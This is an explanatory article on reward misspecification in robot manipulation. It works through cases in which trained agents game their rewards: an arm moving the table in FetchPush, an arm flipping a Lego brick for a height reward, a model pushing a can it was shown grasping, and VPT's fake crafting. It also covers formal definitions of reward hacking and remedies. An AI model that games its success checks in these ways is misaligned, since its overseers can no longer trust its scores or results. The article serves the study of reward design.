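# Reward misspecification in robotic manipulation: how robots pass the success test by unintended physical means

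## How robots are trained and scored on physical tasks

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a robot's training rewards and what the people who set the task want. In robotic manipulation, where robot arms and hands move objects, this mismatch can lead a robot to pass its success test by unintended physical means. For instance, a simulated arm learning to slide a block to a target position on a table got the block there by moving the table. Chopra reported the case on GitHub in 2018, and the Google DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna included it in her list *Specification Gaming Examples*.

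### One training loop

The arm's task was FetchPush, one of a family of simulated tasks that Plappert and colleagues described in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The simulation models the Fetch, a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom and a two-fingered gripper. The arm has to move a box to a target location on the table in front of it. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward.

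Each turn of the loop begins with an observation, in which the program receives the coordinates of the target and the position and velocity of the gripper and the block. *MRHER* (2023), a later paper on the same task, gives the full list of gripper and block measurements. There is no camera, because the simulator holds the exact coordinates. The policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement, then produces an action of four numbers. Three give the desired movement of the gripper, and the fourth opens or closes the fingers.

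A physics engine simulates the effects of each action, applying the same action for 20 steps of 0.002 seconds each. The policy therefore chooses an action every 0.04 seconds, or 25 times a second, which is the frequency *How Far I'll Go* (2022) gives for the Fetch tasks. After each decision, the simulator computes the reward, which in the standard version is 0 if the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise.

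Each attempt lasts for a fixed number of decisions. In the experiments of *To the Max* (2024), the number is 100, or four seconds of simulated time. The full record of an attempt is called a rollout. The learning algorithm uses the rollouts to adjust the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, an action gets credit for everything that comes after it in the rollout, so a good early move can lose its credit because of bad later ones. The arm then tries again with the block and the target in new positions, and repeats this thousands of times. Simulation makes so many repetitions practical. If all goes well, engineers then run the finished policy on a physical arm, which is called sim-to-real transfer.

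The designer's idea of "pushing" affects this loop only through the reward and how the simulated world is built. A policy that brings the two sets of coordinates together another way receives the same reward.

### The reward and the test

The reward is the number that training maximises over an attempt. The success condition is the test, usually on the final state, that decides whether the attempt counts as solved. In the standard FetchPush they are nearly the same, since both depend on whether the block is within 5 cm of the target. Changing either one makes them differ. *To the Max* trained its policies on the distance between object and target but plotted success ratios.

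Their reward is a shaped one, meaning that it also pays for partial progress. The standard reward is sparse: it changes only when the success condition is met. With $d$ for the distance between block and target in metres, the two are

$$r_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le 0.05 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{shaped}} = -d.$$

The numbers in the table below are illustrative. The block starts 30 cm from the target, the attempt lasts 100 decisions, and any push is instantaneous and comes after the fiftieth decision.

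| What happens | Sparse total | Shaped total | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm never touches the block | −100 | −30 | failed |
| A push leaves the block 10 cm from the target | −100 | −20 | failed |
| A push leaves the block 2 cm from the target | −50 | −16 | passed |

The sparse reward gives the first two attempts the same score. An untrained robot's random movements rarely bring a block to its target, so almost every early rollout scores −100 and the algorithm has few differences in score to learn from. Hindsight experience replay, the method used to train the arm that moved the table, addresses this by rescoring a failed rollout as if the block's final position had been the target. This makes many failed rollouts useful for training.

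Reward shaping is the other common method. In the illustrative table, it gives all three attempts different scores, but it gives more points for getting from nothing to a near miss (10) than from a near miss to success (4). Shaping also doesn't guarantee learning. In *To the Max*, a standard algorithm, TD3, failed on FetchPush even with the distance reward. A variant that trained for the highest reward reached in an attempt, instead of the total, did learn to reach the target.

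The more important drawback of shaping here is that the robot is trained on a stand-in for the goal. Dharna and colleagues illustrate this with NetHack, a dungeon game so hard that rewarding only a win gives a learning program no usable signal. Researchers therefore trained programs on the game's score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards winning. In the best-known example from manipulation, a robot arm was rewarded according to the height of a Lego brick's underside, and it flipped the brick over without lifting it.

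A simulator can check a success condition by reading coordinates. On a physical robot, or when success is hard to define with a formula, a success detector decides from observations whether the task is done. The detector can be a person, a sensor or a learned model. Its mistakes can reward a robot that hasn't done the task. For example, a simulated hand earned approval by hovering between the camera and an object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object.

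### Learning from demonstrations

A robot can also learn without any reward. In imitation learning, people record demonstrations of the task done as intended, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until it reproduces the demonstrator's action in each situation. This training has no score to exploit, but the policy's skill depends on what the demonstrations cover. Developers often add a second stage of training with a reward to improve the policy beyond that.

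The second stage, tuning by reward, brings back the problem of misspecified rewards, as happened in the video game Minecraft. Dharna and colleagues recount how OpenAI researchers trained a program called VPT. The researchers used a small set of labelled recordings to build a model that infers which keys a player pressed between two frames. They used that model to label a huge collection of online videos, then trained a policy to imitate the players. Finally, they tuned the policy with rewards for obtaining items. It learned to click on a recipe and quickly close the inventory, which made the item appear there without being crafted. The reward function counted the item even though it was useless.

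A version that had imitated only the first minutes of human games avoided this problem. The researchers hypothesized that it had a firmer habit of crafting things properly. If they are right, demonstrations influence which exploits a policy finds, and choosing them well offers partial protection.

This matters for current robots because many of them run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. RT-2, from 2023, is an early example, and Dharna and colleagues cite it among systems that generalise better than policies trained from scratch. Developers usually start these models on demonstrations and now often tune them further using a reward. Flaws in the reward or the success detector can then affect a policy that began by imitating the demonstrations faithfully. The Minecraft case shows how this can happen,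 but a game inventory is very different from a physical gripper, and the case doesn't measure how large the risk is on real tasks.

### Exploits and other failures

An exploit is behaviour that earns the reward or passes the success condition by means the designer did not intend. It is also called specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the first term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the older term, reward hacking, for cases where an easy solution maximises the objective as written but defeats its purpose. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own vision.

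Dharna and colleagues sort exploits by whether the designer has to fix the reward, because it encourages the wrong behaviour, or the environment, because it contains a glitch or lacks a constraint even though the reward is reasonable. They admit that the line is fuzzy. In one of their cases, learning programs meant to command units in the game StarCraft II moved them outside the zone the programs controlled, and the game's own, fairly competent AI took over the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary, so the exploit counted as an environment problem. If they had added a penalty to the reward instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a reward problem.

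An exploit is harder to notice than plain incompetence because it earns a good score. An arm that knocks the block onto the floor fails the test, and its low score shows the failure. Krakovna distinguished the two when she introduced her list in *Specification gaming examples in AI* in 2018, saying she wanted behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the target was at the left edge of the table in every training attempt. A policy that always pushes the block left would earn full reward, because that is where the block should go. If the target were then moved to the right, the arm would still push the block to the left edge and fail. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system's capabilities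 carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. This arm would need training with targets in more places, and rewriting the reward would not help.

A designer's intentions are not always clear beforehand. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller for the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne. It held the plasma stable, as asked, but did so partly by using coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The plasma physicists asked the team never to do it again. No one had written down a rule against using those coils because no human engineer would have considered it. The team removed the coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it.

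### Where the known cases come from

Most of the evidence on exploits is anecdotes that researchers have collected. Krakovna compiled one collection from earlier lists and from contributions submitted through a form. A public copy whose newest entries date from 2021 has about sixty rows, and only around half a dozen concern robots that handle objects. Much of the rest concerns video games and simulated creatures.

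Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Researchers in their field breed candidate designs in a computer and keep those with the best "fitness", a score that serves the same purpose as a reward. The accounts are often detailed enough to show the mechanism. Krcah, for example, bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers and stood still. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures then improved almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they were long poles with a heavy head that toppled over and swung the foot into the air.

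*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, is a sequel that covers machine learning more widely. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new first-hand accounts and 10 come from the public record. Its only case of robotic manipulation is the hand in front of the camera, which OpenAI had already described in 2017.

The collections also overlap. Krakovna's list takes many rows from Lehman and colleagues, and both that list and *AI Finds A Way* include the hand in front of the camera. Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*. Agreement between the collections is weak confirmation because they largely share stories and authors.

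In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna judges the evidence for specification gaming to be strong and cites more than 70 empirical examples, as well as examples from human systems. Her judgment seems right as to whether specification gaming happens, since a single well-documented case would show that. A designer can also learn from a good anecdote how the exploit worked and what stopped it.

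The collections don't show how often such exploits occur. Contributors sent in cases that surprised them, editors kept the best, and nobody counted the training runs in which the robot slid the block to its target as intended. Sixty cases could come from six hundred runs or from six million. Exploits may also be more common than the collections suggest, because Lehman and colleagues note that researchers tend to fix such bugs and move on, sharing the story by word of mouth if at all, and an exploit that no one noticed cannot be listed. They also say that mismatched objectives are probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but this is an experienced guess about surprises and doesn't give a rate per run. Measuring that rate would require choosing the tasks in advance, training many policies on each, and watching what every successful policy does.

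## Writing the success condition: the moved table and the pushed can

Anyone who sets a robot a task has to define success. For FetchPush, OpenAI's researchers wrote a test that only compares two positions, so a block can pass by riding on a moving table as well as by sliding across a still one. In 2025, a different robot model passed a similar test by pushing a can that its demonstrators had always picked up. The researchers who saw this welcomed it, but the moved table was listed as a failure.

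### The record of the table case

The evidence for the moved table is thin. *Specification Gaming Examples* gives the case one row, with a one-sentence description. The row credits Matthew Rahtz with supplying the case and links to issue 920 on the GitHub page of OpenAI Gym, the software collection that included FetchPush-v0. Unlike many other rows, it doesn't link to a video.

Later writers mostly know the case through that list. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites it from there and groups it with the flipped brick as physical manipulation of objects in unanticipated ways. He puts programs that exploit simulation engine bugs in a separate group. He may be too confident in this grouping, because programmers normally use GitHub issues to report software defects.

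The model file, which describes every object in the simulated scene, would show which kind of case it was. FetchPush runs on a physics engine called MuJoCo, where an object placed directly in the world can move only if the model file gives it a joint. If the table in v0 had a joint, the arm moved it in a physically ordinary way, because the scene left it free to move. If it had none, the movement Chopra reported needs another explanation, such as a simulation error.

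The published documentation doesn't show whether the v0 table had a joint, whether any later version let the table move, or how many of Chopra's training runs ended this way. The version history in the Farama Foundation's *Push*, the current manual page for the task, starts at v1. It lists changes to the software that connects to MuJoCo and fixes to how the scene resets and where it starts, but no change to the table. The case is still useful as a worked problem because the success condition is public, so anyone can calculate what it would reward if the table did move.

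### What the test leaves out

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, wrote the test for an earlier version of the same pushing task. With $g$ for the target, $s$ for the state of the simulated world and $\epsilon$ for the tolerance, it is

$$f_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |g - s_{\text{object}}| \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

FetchPush uses 5 cm for $\epsilon$. Both positions are measured from a fixed point in the room. The table's position is not in the formula or in the 25 numbers that the policy receives about the gripper and the block. The test measures pushing only if the block's position in the room changes when, and only when, something moves it across the table. Breaking this condition fits Manheim's category of causal model failure, in which optimisation breaks a causal link assumed in the model.

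The designers did restrict the robot's method in one way, by locking its fingers closed to prevent grasping. The gripper part of each action therefore does nothing in this task. The trained arms usually learned a mixture of pushing and rolling the box. Rolling isn't quite what "push" suggests, but the designers reported it without treating it as a problem.

A robot can also pass the test without moving. According to the Farama Foundation, the simulator draws the target at random from a square 30 cm wide, centred under the gripper's starting position. It draws the block's starting place from the same square, but at least 10 cm from the centre. Those ranges imply that the block starts within 5 cm of the target, close enough to pass, in about 7% of attempts.

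In a hypothetical example, the target is 15 cm to the right of the block. The arm pushes the table 12 cm to the right, slowly enough that friction carries the block along. The target is a fixed point in the room, so the block is now 3 cm from it and the attempt passes.

An obvious repair is to measure both positions relative to the table. If the table has moved $t$ cm to the right and the block has moved $b$ cm to the right in the room, the formula for the remaining distance changes from $|15 - b|$ to $|15 - (b - t)|$. The shove now earns nothing, since $b$ and $t$ are both 12 and the distance is still 15 cm. But the arm could jerk the table 12 cm to the left, so fast that the block slips and stays where it was in the room. Then $b = 0$ and $t = -12$, and the block is 3 cm from the target as measured on the table.

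| What the arm does (illustrative) | Distance measured in the room | Distance measured on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the block 12 cm to the right | 3 cm, passed | 3 cm, passed |
| Shoves the table 12 cm to the right, block rides along | 3 cm, passed | 15 cm, failed |
| Jerks the table 12 cm to the left, block stays behind | 15 cm, failed | 3 cm, passed |

Tilting the table until the block slides would also pass the repaired test. How easily the block slips depends on friction. With an illustrative friction coefficient of 0.5, it starts to slip once the table accelerates at more than about 4.9 metres per second squared, so the same arm could carry the block along with a gentle shove or leave it behind with a sharp one. Manheim uses the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" for this pattern, in which an optimiser gets around a new limit with a strategy close to its old one. A test that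 required both distances to be small would rule out the pure shove and the pure jerk listed in the table above, but it would still pass an arm that tilted the table, let the block slide and then set the table back.

### How hindsight experience replay would credit a shove

Chopra's arm learned by hindsight experience replay, which rescores failed attempts. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare the method to a hockey player who misses the net on the right and learns that the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

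The method needs a policy that takes the target as an input, so that a single policy can aim for many targets. After each attempt, the algorithm stores every step in memory with the original target and the reward it earned. It then picks a substitute target (in the simplest version, the block's final position), recalculates the reward for every step and stores the steps again. This is valid because the target affects the robot's actions but not the physics. The learning algorithm must also be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions the current policy wouldn't have taken.

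A puzzle without a robot shows how much hindsight experience replay can help. A program is given a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and must match a target row by flipping one bit at a time. It gets −1 for every step on which the rows differ. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a program that flips bits at random will almost never reach the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with hindsight experience replay solved it up to 50.

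To choose a substitute target, the algorithm needs a rule that takes any state of the world and returns a target which that state satisfies. For the pushing task, the rule is

$$m(s) = s_{\text{object}}.$$

It returns the block's position and discards the rest of the state, including how the block got there. Neither Andrychowicz and colleagues nor the list entry discusses what this means for a movable table, so the following example is analysis. Suppose an early, random movement knocks the table and the block 12 cm to the right while the target lies far to the left. Every step earns −1 under the original target, but the last steps earn 0 under the substitute target, which gives the algorithm an example of how to reach a point 12 cm to the right. If the gripper had pushed the block instead, the stored example would differ only in the recorded movements of the gripper and the block.

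Such examples could matter a great deal early in training. If the block never moves during an attempt, the substitute target is the block's starting place, and the policy learns only to leave the block alone. The useful examples are those in which the block moved. A table is much larger than a block, so a flailing arm might well hit it more often. If it did, the policy would have more examples of moving the block by moving the table than by touching the block, and it would improve sooner at using the table.

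The source of the fault would still be the success condition, not hindsight experience replay. The condition gives a shove and a push the same reward, so any algorithm that happened to try the shove could learn it. The rescoring would only let the algorithm learn from a shove before it had ever reached a real target.

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* describes a related weakness of the method, using a hypothetical action that sends the robot to a random state and ends the attempt. The algorithm can rescore the attempt as a success at reaching whatever state results, so the action looks perfect in hindsight although it is useless for reaching a chosen target. Plappert and colleagues hadn't seen this happen in practice. A violent jerk of the table that throws the block somewhere unpredictable would come close to such an action. Tests on new targets would expose the jerk, because the block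 would usually land in the wrong place, but they would not expose a steady shove that the policy could aim.

The published results for FetchPush show why an aimed shove of the table could go unnoticed. Plappert and colleagues trained each policy on 95,000 attempts, about 53 hours of simulated time. After every 1,900 attempts, they measured the success rate on test attempts, and they plotted the median over five training runs. This is a careful way to compare algorithms, but a policy that shoved the table would raise the success rate just as much as one that pushed the block.

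### When a higher score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a mathematical definition that fits the comparison between pushing and shoving. They consider two rewards: a proxy, which the robot is trained on, and a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

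$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the proxy reward is 1 for each attempt that passes the FetchPush test, and the true reward is 1 only if the block also reached the target by sliding or rolling across a table that stayed put. If a policy that pushes the block passes 70% of its attempts, it averages 0.7 under both rewards. If a policy that shoves the table passes 90%, it averages 0.9 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward. The FetchPush test is therefore hackable when the table can move.

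Because the inequalities are strict, pushing and shoving wouldn't meet the definition if both passed 90% of attempts, since switching between them wouldn't raise the proxy. Training would favor neither policy, and the outcome would depend on which one it found first. Shoving the table and doing nothing don't meet the definition either, because both earn 0 under the true reward. A designer who objected to the moved table would have to give it a negative value for this pair to qualify.

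Skalse and colleagues then asked when a proxy can be safe from hacking altogether. If the robot may use any policy, including those that choose their actions partly at random, the answer is almost never. Either one of the two rewards must be constant, so that it gives every policy the same total, or the two must rank all policies in the same order. The reason is geometric. A policy's average total is a sum over situations and actions,

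$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps usually counting for less. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward defines a direction in which its own total rises fastest. Unless the two directions match, some small step goes up for the proxy and down for the true reward. The full set of randomised policies always has room for such a step.

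This result shows only that a bad switch exists somewhere among all possible policies. It doesn't show whether training would make that switch or how much would be lost, so a hackable proxy can still produce a good robot. Skalse and colleagues also showed that useful proxies that can't be hacked do exist if the robot is confined to a finite set of policies. A designer can therefore work on which policies training is likely to reach, as well as on the wording of the test.

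### The pushed can

Demonstrations are one way to limit that range, but they can limit it only loosely. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (September 2025), Li, Zuo and colleagues took a vision-language-action model that had learned by imitating demonstrations and tuned it in simulation with a reward that depended only on whether each attempt succeeded. In the task "move can pot", the robot has to put a can beside a pot. In every demonstration the robot grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. After tuning, the model pushed the can into place.

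Tuning raised the success rate of a model that had imitated 1,000 demonstrations from 28.1% to 61.2%. A model that had imitated only 100 went from 9.4% to 51.6%, well above what the model with ten times as many demonstrations had achieved before tuning. These rates count both pushed and carried cans as successes, so they don't measure how much of the gain came from pushing.

Li and colleagues named the behaviour "pushcut", for a shortcut by pushing, and presented it as an efficient discovery. The model may well have discovered it through failed grasps, though this is conjecture. A hand that closes too early or arrives slightly off line knocks the can sideways. Occasionally the can stops beside the pot, the attempt passes, and the algorithm makes the movements that caused this more likely. Pushing may then improve faster than grasping because fewer stages can go wrong.

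As in the table case, the test checks where an object ends up, and the trained model got it there in a way the designers did not have in mind. In FetchPush, the designers locked the fingers so that the arm would have to push. In the can task, the demonstrators always grasped the can, but the test did not require the model to do so.

### When an unplanned means is a fault

In the DeepMind essay where they defined specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) consider such behaviour from two perspectives. For someone developing learning algorithms, a loophole is a good sign because it shows that the algorithm can achieve the objective it was given, but it is a problem for someone who wants the bricks stacked. This partly explains the difference in reception, since Li and colleagues were presenting a training method, and a model that goes beyond its demonstrations reflects well on the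 method.

The purpose of the research can't be the whole answer, though, since someone who needed a can moved might be happy with a push. Manheim quotes Liu and colleagues as saying that a complex activity can often be performed in several ways, and adds that not all of them should count as valid. Deciding which ones do requires more information than the object's final position.

One such fact is what else the robot's action changed. Moving the table moves everything on it, and may block a doorway or pull a cable, while a pushed can normally disturbs only what lies in its path. Another is what the written target stood for. The FetchPush designers used a point in the room as a convenient way to specify a place on the table, but once the table moves, the point no longer marks that place. If the purpose had been to bring the block under a fixed camera, the room position would have been the real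 goal, and moving the table might have been a sensible way to reach it. The real goal for the can seems to be a position beside the pot, which pushing achieves.

Whether the push is acceptable also depends on the conditions in which it has to work. A push works well with a closed, upright can on a smooth surface, but it may spill the contents of a full, open can, and it fails if there is a ridge between the can and the pot. A grasp might handle both cases. If the robot will meet such conditions, the push is a fault even though every simulated attempt that used it ended correctly.

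The success rate may also be used to measure a particular skill. Someone who reads 61.2% on "move can pot" as the rate at which the model can grasp and place a can would be misled, even if the pushes were good. On this view, pushing the can is a good solution to the task as worded, but it makes the task a flawed measure of grasping. Moving the table is a fault in both respects, because the robot was meant to push the block across the table and the score was meant to measure how well an algorithm learns to do that.

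If designers had to list the permitted means in advance, they would rule out everything they hadn't planned and lose many of the solutions that make training on plain success or failure worthwhile. This is a good argument against requiring such a list. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted robots to learn from plain success or failure partly because designers don't always know what acceptable behaviour will look like. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert and colleagues add that a reward for closeness to the goal biases the policy towards a particular strategy. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, which announced the FetchPush family, made the plain reward the default and encouraged everyone to use it, on the grounds that it is more realistic for robotics.

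It is probably better to leave the means open and write down the limits. Before training, a designer can usually list what must stay in place, what the robot may touch and under which conditions the result must hold. "The table stays put" and "the can must not spill" are short and still allow pushing, rolling and grasping. The list will be incomplete, as it was for the fusion reactor in Lausanne, where no one had thought to rule out the coils, but it still lets people decide whether a surprising solution is acceptable without relying on how clever it looks.

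### What the remedies cost

The simplest fix for the table case is to attach the table to the floor, which in MuJoCo means leaving out its joint. This adds no training time and prevents the robot from shoving, jerking or tilting the table. But it works only against exploits that somebody has seen or foreseen, and it makes the simulation less realistic, since real tables can move. Physical restrictions can also fail. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had purposely disabled. The arm hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open.

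Another option is to add conditions to the test. ManiSkill, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, requires the object to be in place and the robot to be still at the end. An arm that is still moving as it sweeps the object through the target would therefore fail. An arm that shoves the table and then stops could still pass. Requiring the table to have moved less than 1 cm would prevent this, and a simulator can check that easily because it holds the table's exact position.

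Each added condition makes success rarer, which makes learning harder when the reward depends only on success. Suppose that one random attempt in 100 leaves the block on the target and that, independently, the robot is still at the end of one attempt in ten. Only one attempt in 1,000 then meets both conditions and receives a different reward from the rest. Designers often respond by adding rewards for partial progress, but robots can exploit those too.

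Extra conditions can also break an assumption of hindsight experience replay, that every state satisfies some target. Once the test requires an unmoved table, a state in which the table has moved satisfies no target. The algorithm can still run, because it recalculates the reward for each substitute target, and attempts in which the robot shoved the table remain failures. But the programmer has to include the table's position in the data used for the recalculation. Otherwise, the recalculated rewards will count the shove as a success while the real test counts it as a failure, and the policy will learn from contradictory examples.

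A more general approach is to charge the robot for side effects without naming them one by one. The reward becomes

$$r' = r - \lambda\, \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much the robot has changed the world and $\lambda$ sets the price. Two proposals differ in how they define $\Delta$. Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, charges the robot for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. It charges the robot for changing how well it could pursue them, whether the change is for better or worse.

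Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation could penalize moving the table differently. The arm may be able to shove the table back, in which case few situations have become much harder to reach and the relative reachability penalty would be small. If the table has slid out of the arm's range, that penalty would be large. Attainable utility preservation could penalize the shove in both cases, provided that some of the auxiliary goals depend on where the table is. Both methods would also penalize some changes that the task requires, since moving the block also changes the world.

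The size of the penalty is hard to choose. In an illustrative FetchPush attempt of 50 decisions, an arm that does nothing scores −50. A shove brings the block within 5 cm of the target after 15 decisions and scores −15, while a more careful push takes 20 decisions and scores −20. If the push incurs no penalty, a total penalty of more than 5 for the shove makes pushing the better choice. But early in training the robot may not know how to push, so its alternative to shoving is to do nothing, and the penalty has to exceed 35 to discourage the shove. A penalty that large may teach the robot to touch nothing, especially if $\Delta$ also counts the block. Both teams first tested their penalties in small grid worlds, where a program can compare situations directly. A simulated arm can be in a practically unlimited number of positions, so a learned model would have to estimate the penalty, and the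 policy could exploit any errors in that model.

The remaining remedy is to keep the policy close to its demonstrations. Developers do this by subtracting a penalty that grows as the tuned policy's choices diverge from those of the policy that imitated people. They don't have to list forbidden effects. The penalty would discourage shoving a table as long as no demonstrator had done so, and it would also have discouraged pushing the can. Li and colleagues left this penalty out of their tuning, so the policy was freer to develop a method that nobody had demonstrated.

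This remedy limits improvement more when the starting policy is poor. The model trained on 100 demonstrations failed more than 90% of its attempts before tuning, so a strong penalty would have kept it close to behaviour that mostly didn't work. A weak penalty would have allowed more improvement but also more unplanned methods, both useful and harmful. With better demonstrations, the penalty can be stronger without limiting improvement as much, but people have to record those demonstrations. In FetchPush, the arm started from random movements, and there were no demonstrations to stay close to.

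## Rewarding partial progress: the flipped brick

A robot can succeed too rarely to learn from success alone, so designers often reward partial progress as well. In the best-known failure of this approach, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. They rewarded the arm for raising the first brick, but it turned the brick over instead of lifting it.

### Why stacking needed more than a success reward

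In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) simulated a Jaco arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Two Lego Duplo bricks lay on a table, and the arm had to pick up one and press it onto the other. The policy received the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and their distances from the point where the fingertips would meet. Every 0.05 seconds, it set the speed of all nine joints, six in the arm and three in the gripper, for 150 steps (7.5 seconds). The sparse reward was 1 for each step in which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise.

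Popov and colleagues found that the sparse reward worked for each half of the task separately. Their most data-efficient version learned to grasp after about 2,000 attempts and to stack a brick already in the gripper after about 1,300. The same kind of reward produced no progress on the full task.

Multiplying the chances explains the difference. Suppose random movements lift the brick in one attempt in 1,000 and, once the robot is holding the brick, stack it in one attempt in 1,000. Both then happen in one attempt in a million, and a million attempts of 7.5 seconds take 87 days.

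The researchers therefore divided the task into stages and paid for each one. Their final list had five components:

| Component | When it pays | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The meeting point of the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Approach the brick | Rises as the fingertips get closer to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
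| Approach the stacking place | Rises as the held brick gets closer to its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The grasp component uses the brick's height as a proxy for whether the fingers hold it, on the assumption that a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. While designing the reward, the researchers calculated the height from the wrong reference point on the brick, so the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick.

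### Why turning the brick over paid

The reference point was on the brick's bottom face, the side without studs. Some accounts, including the DeepMind essay on specification gaming, suggest that the reward grew with the height of that face. In a comment below the essay, a reader asked why the arm didn't stack the brick upside down on the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. Krakovna replied with a correction, saying that the arm received a fixed reward once the face was more than 3 cm up. Under a fixed reward, the extra height would have taken more work and earned no more reward.

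The height a flip provides depends on the size of the brick. *LEGO® brick dimensions*, an unofficial reference page, gives 31.8 by 15.8 by 9.6 mm for a standard brick with two rows of four studs, and *How big is a LEGO® stud?*, from the same site, gives a stud height of 1.8 mm. Duplo bricks are twice as large in each dimension, so the Duplo version would be about 6.4 cm long, 3.2 cm wide and 1.9 cm high, with studs nearly 0.4 cm high.

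| Position of the brick | Centre of the bottom face | Lowest point of the brick |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| On its long side | 1.6 cm | 0 cm |
| Upside down, resting on its studs | 2.3 cm | 0 cm |
| Standing on its short end | 3.2 cm | 0 cm |
| Upright, held 3 cm above the table | 3.0 cm | 3.0 cm |

Turning over a real Duplo brick of this shape raises its bottom face by 2.3 cm without lifting the brick off the table. A 3 cm threshold would therefore narrowly fail to reward a complete flip, but it would reward the arm for standing the brick on end. Popov and colleagues don't give the dimensions of their simulated bricks, and the faulty version of the reward may have differed from the published one in more than its reference point, so this calculation explains the mechanism but can't reconstruct the run. A simple fix is to measure the height of the brick's lowest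 point, which stays at 0 however the brick rests on the table.

The robot received the grasping reward at every step, so flipping the brick early led to a large total reward. The totals below are illustrative and assume a reward of 0.25 per step for a raised bottom face and 1 per step for stacked bricks, over 150 steps.

| What the arm does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never moves the brick | 0 |
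| Turns the brick over at step 20 and waits | 32.5 |
| Lifts the brick at step 40 and holds it up | 27.5 |
| Lifts the brick at step 40 and stacks it at step 80 | 80 |

Flipping earns more than holding because it is quicker and the brick then stays in position by itself. Stacking earns far more than either, so in this example the flip isn't the best policy even under the faulty reward. But training improves a policy by small changes, and almost every small change to the flipping policy lowers its reward. An upside-down brick can't be pressed onto the studs of the other brick, so the arm would have to turn it back, lose 0.25 per step while doing so, and then learn to grasp.

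The flip is also easier to discover than a grasp. To lift the brick, the fingers have to be on opposite sides, close firmly enough and stay closed while the arm rises. To tip it, one finger has to catch an edge and move up, supporting only half of the brick's weight while the table supports the rest. As an illustration, if each of four steps in a grasp happens by chance one time in ten, a grasp happens in one attempt in 10,000, while a tip that needs two such steps happens in one attempt in 100. Not every contact would tip the brick, however. A horizontal push at the top of its long side would make it slide instead unless the friction coefficient between brick and table were above about 0.8.

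### Other failures and the reward that worked

Popov and colleagues reported two more failures from designing this reward. In one, the reaching and grasping components produced a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the arm would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

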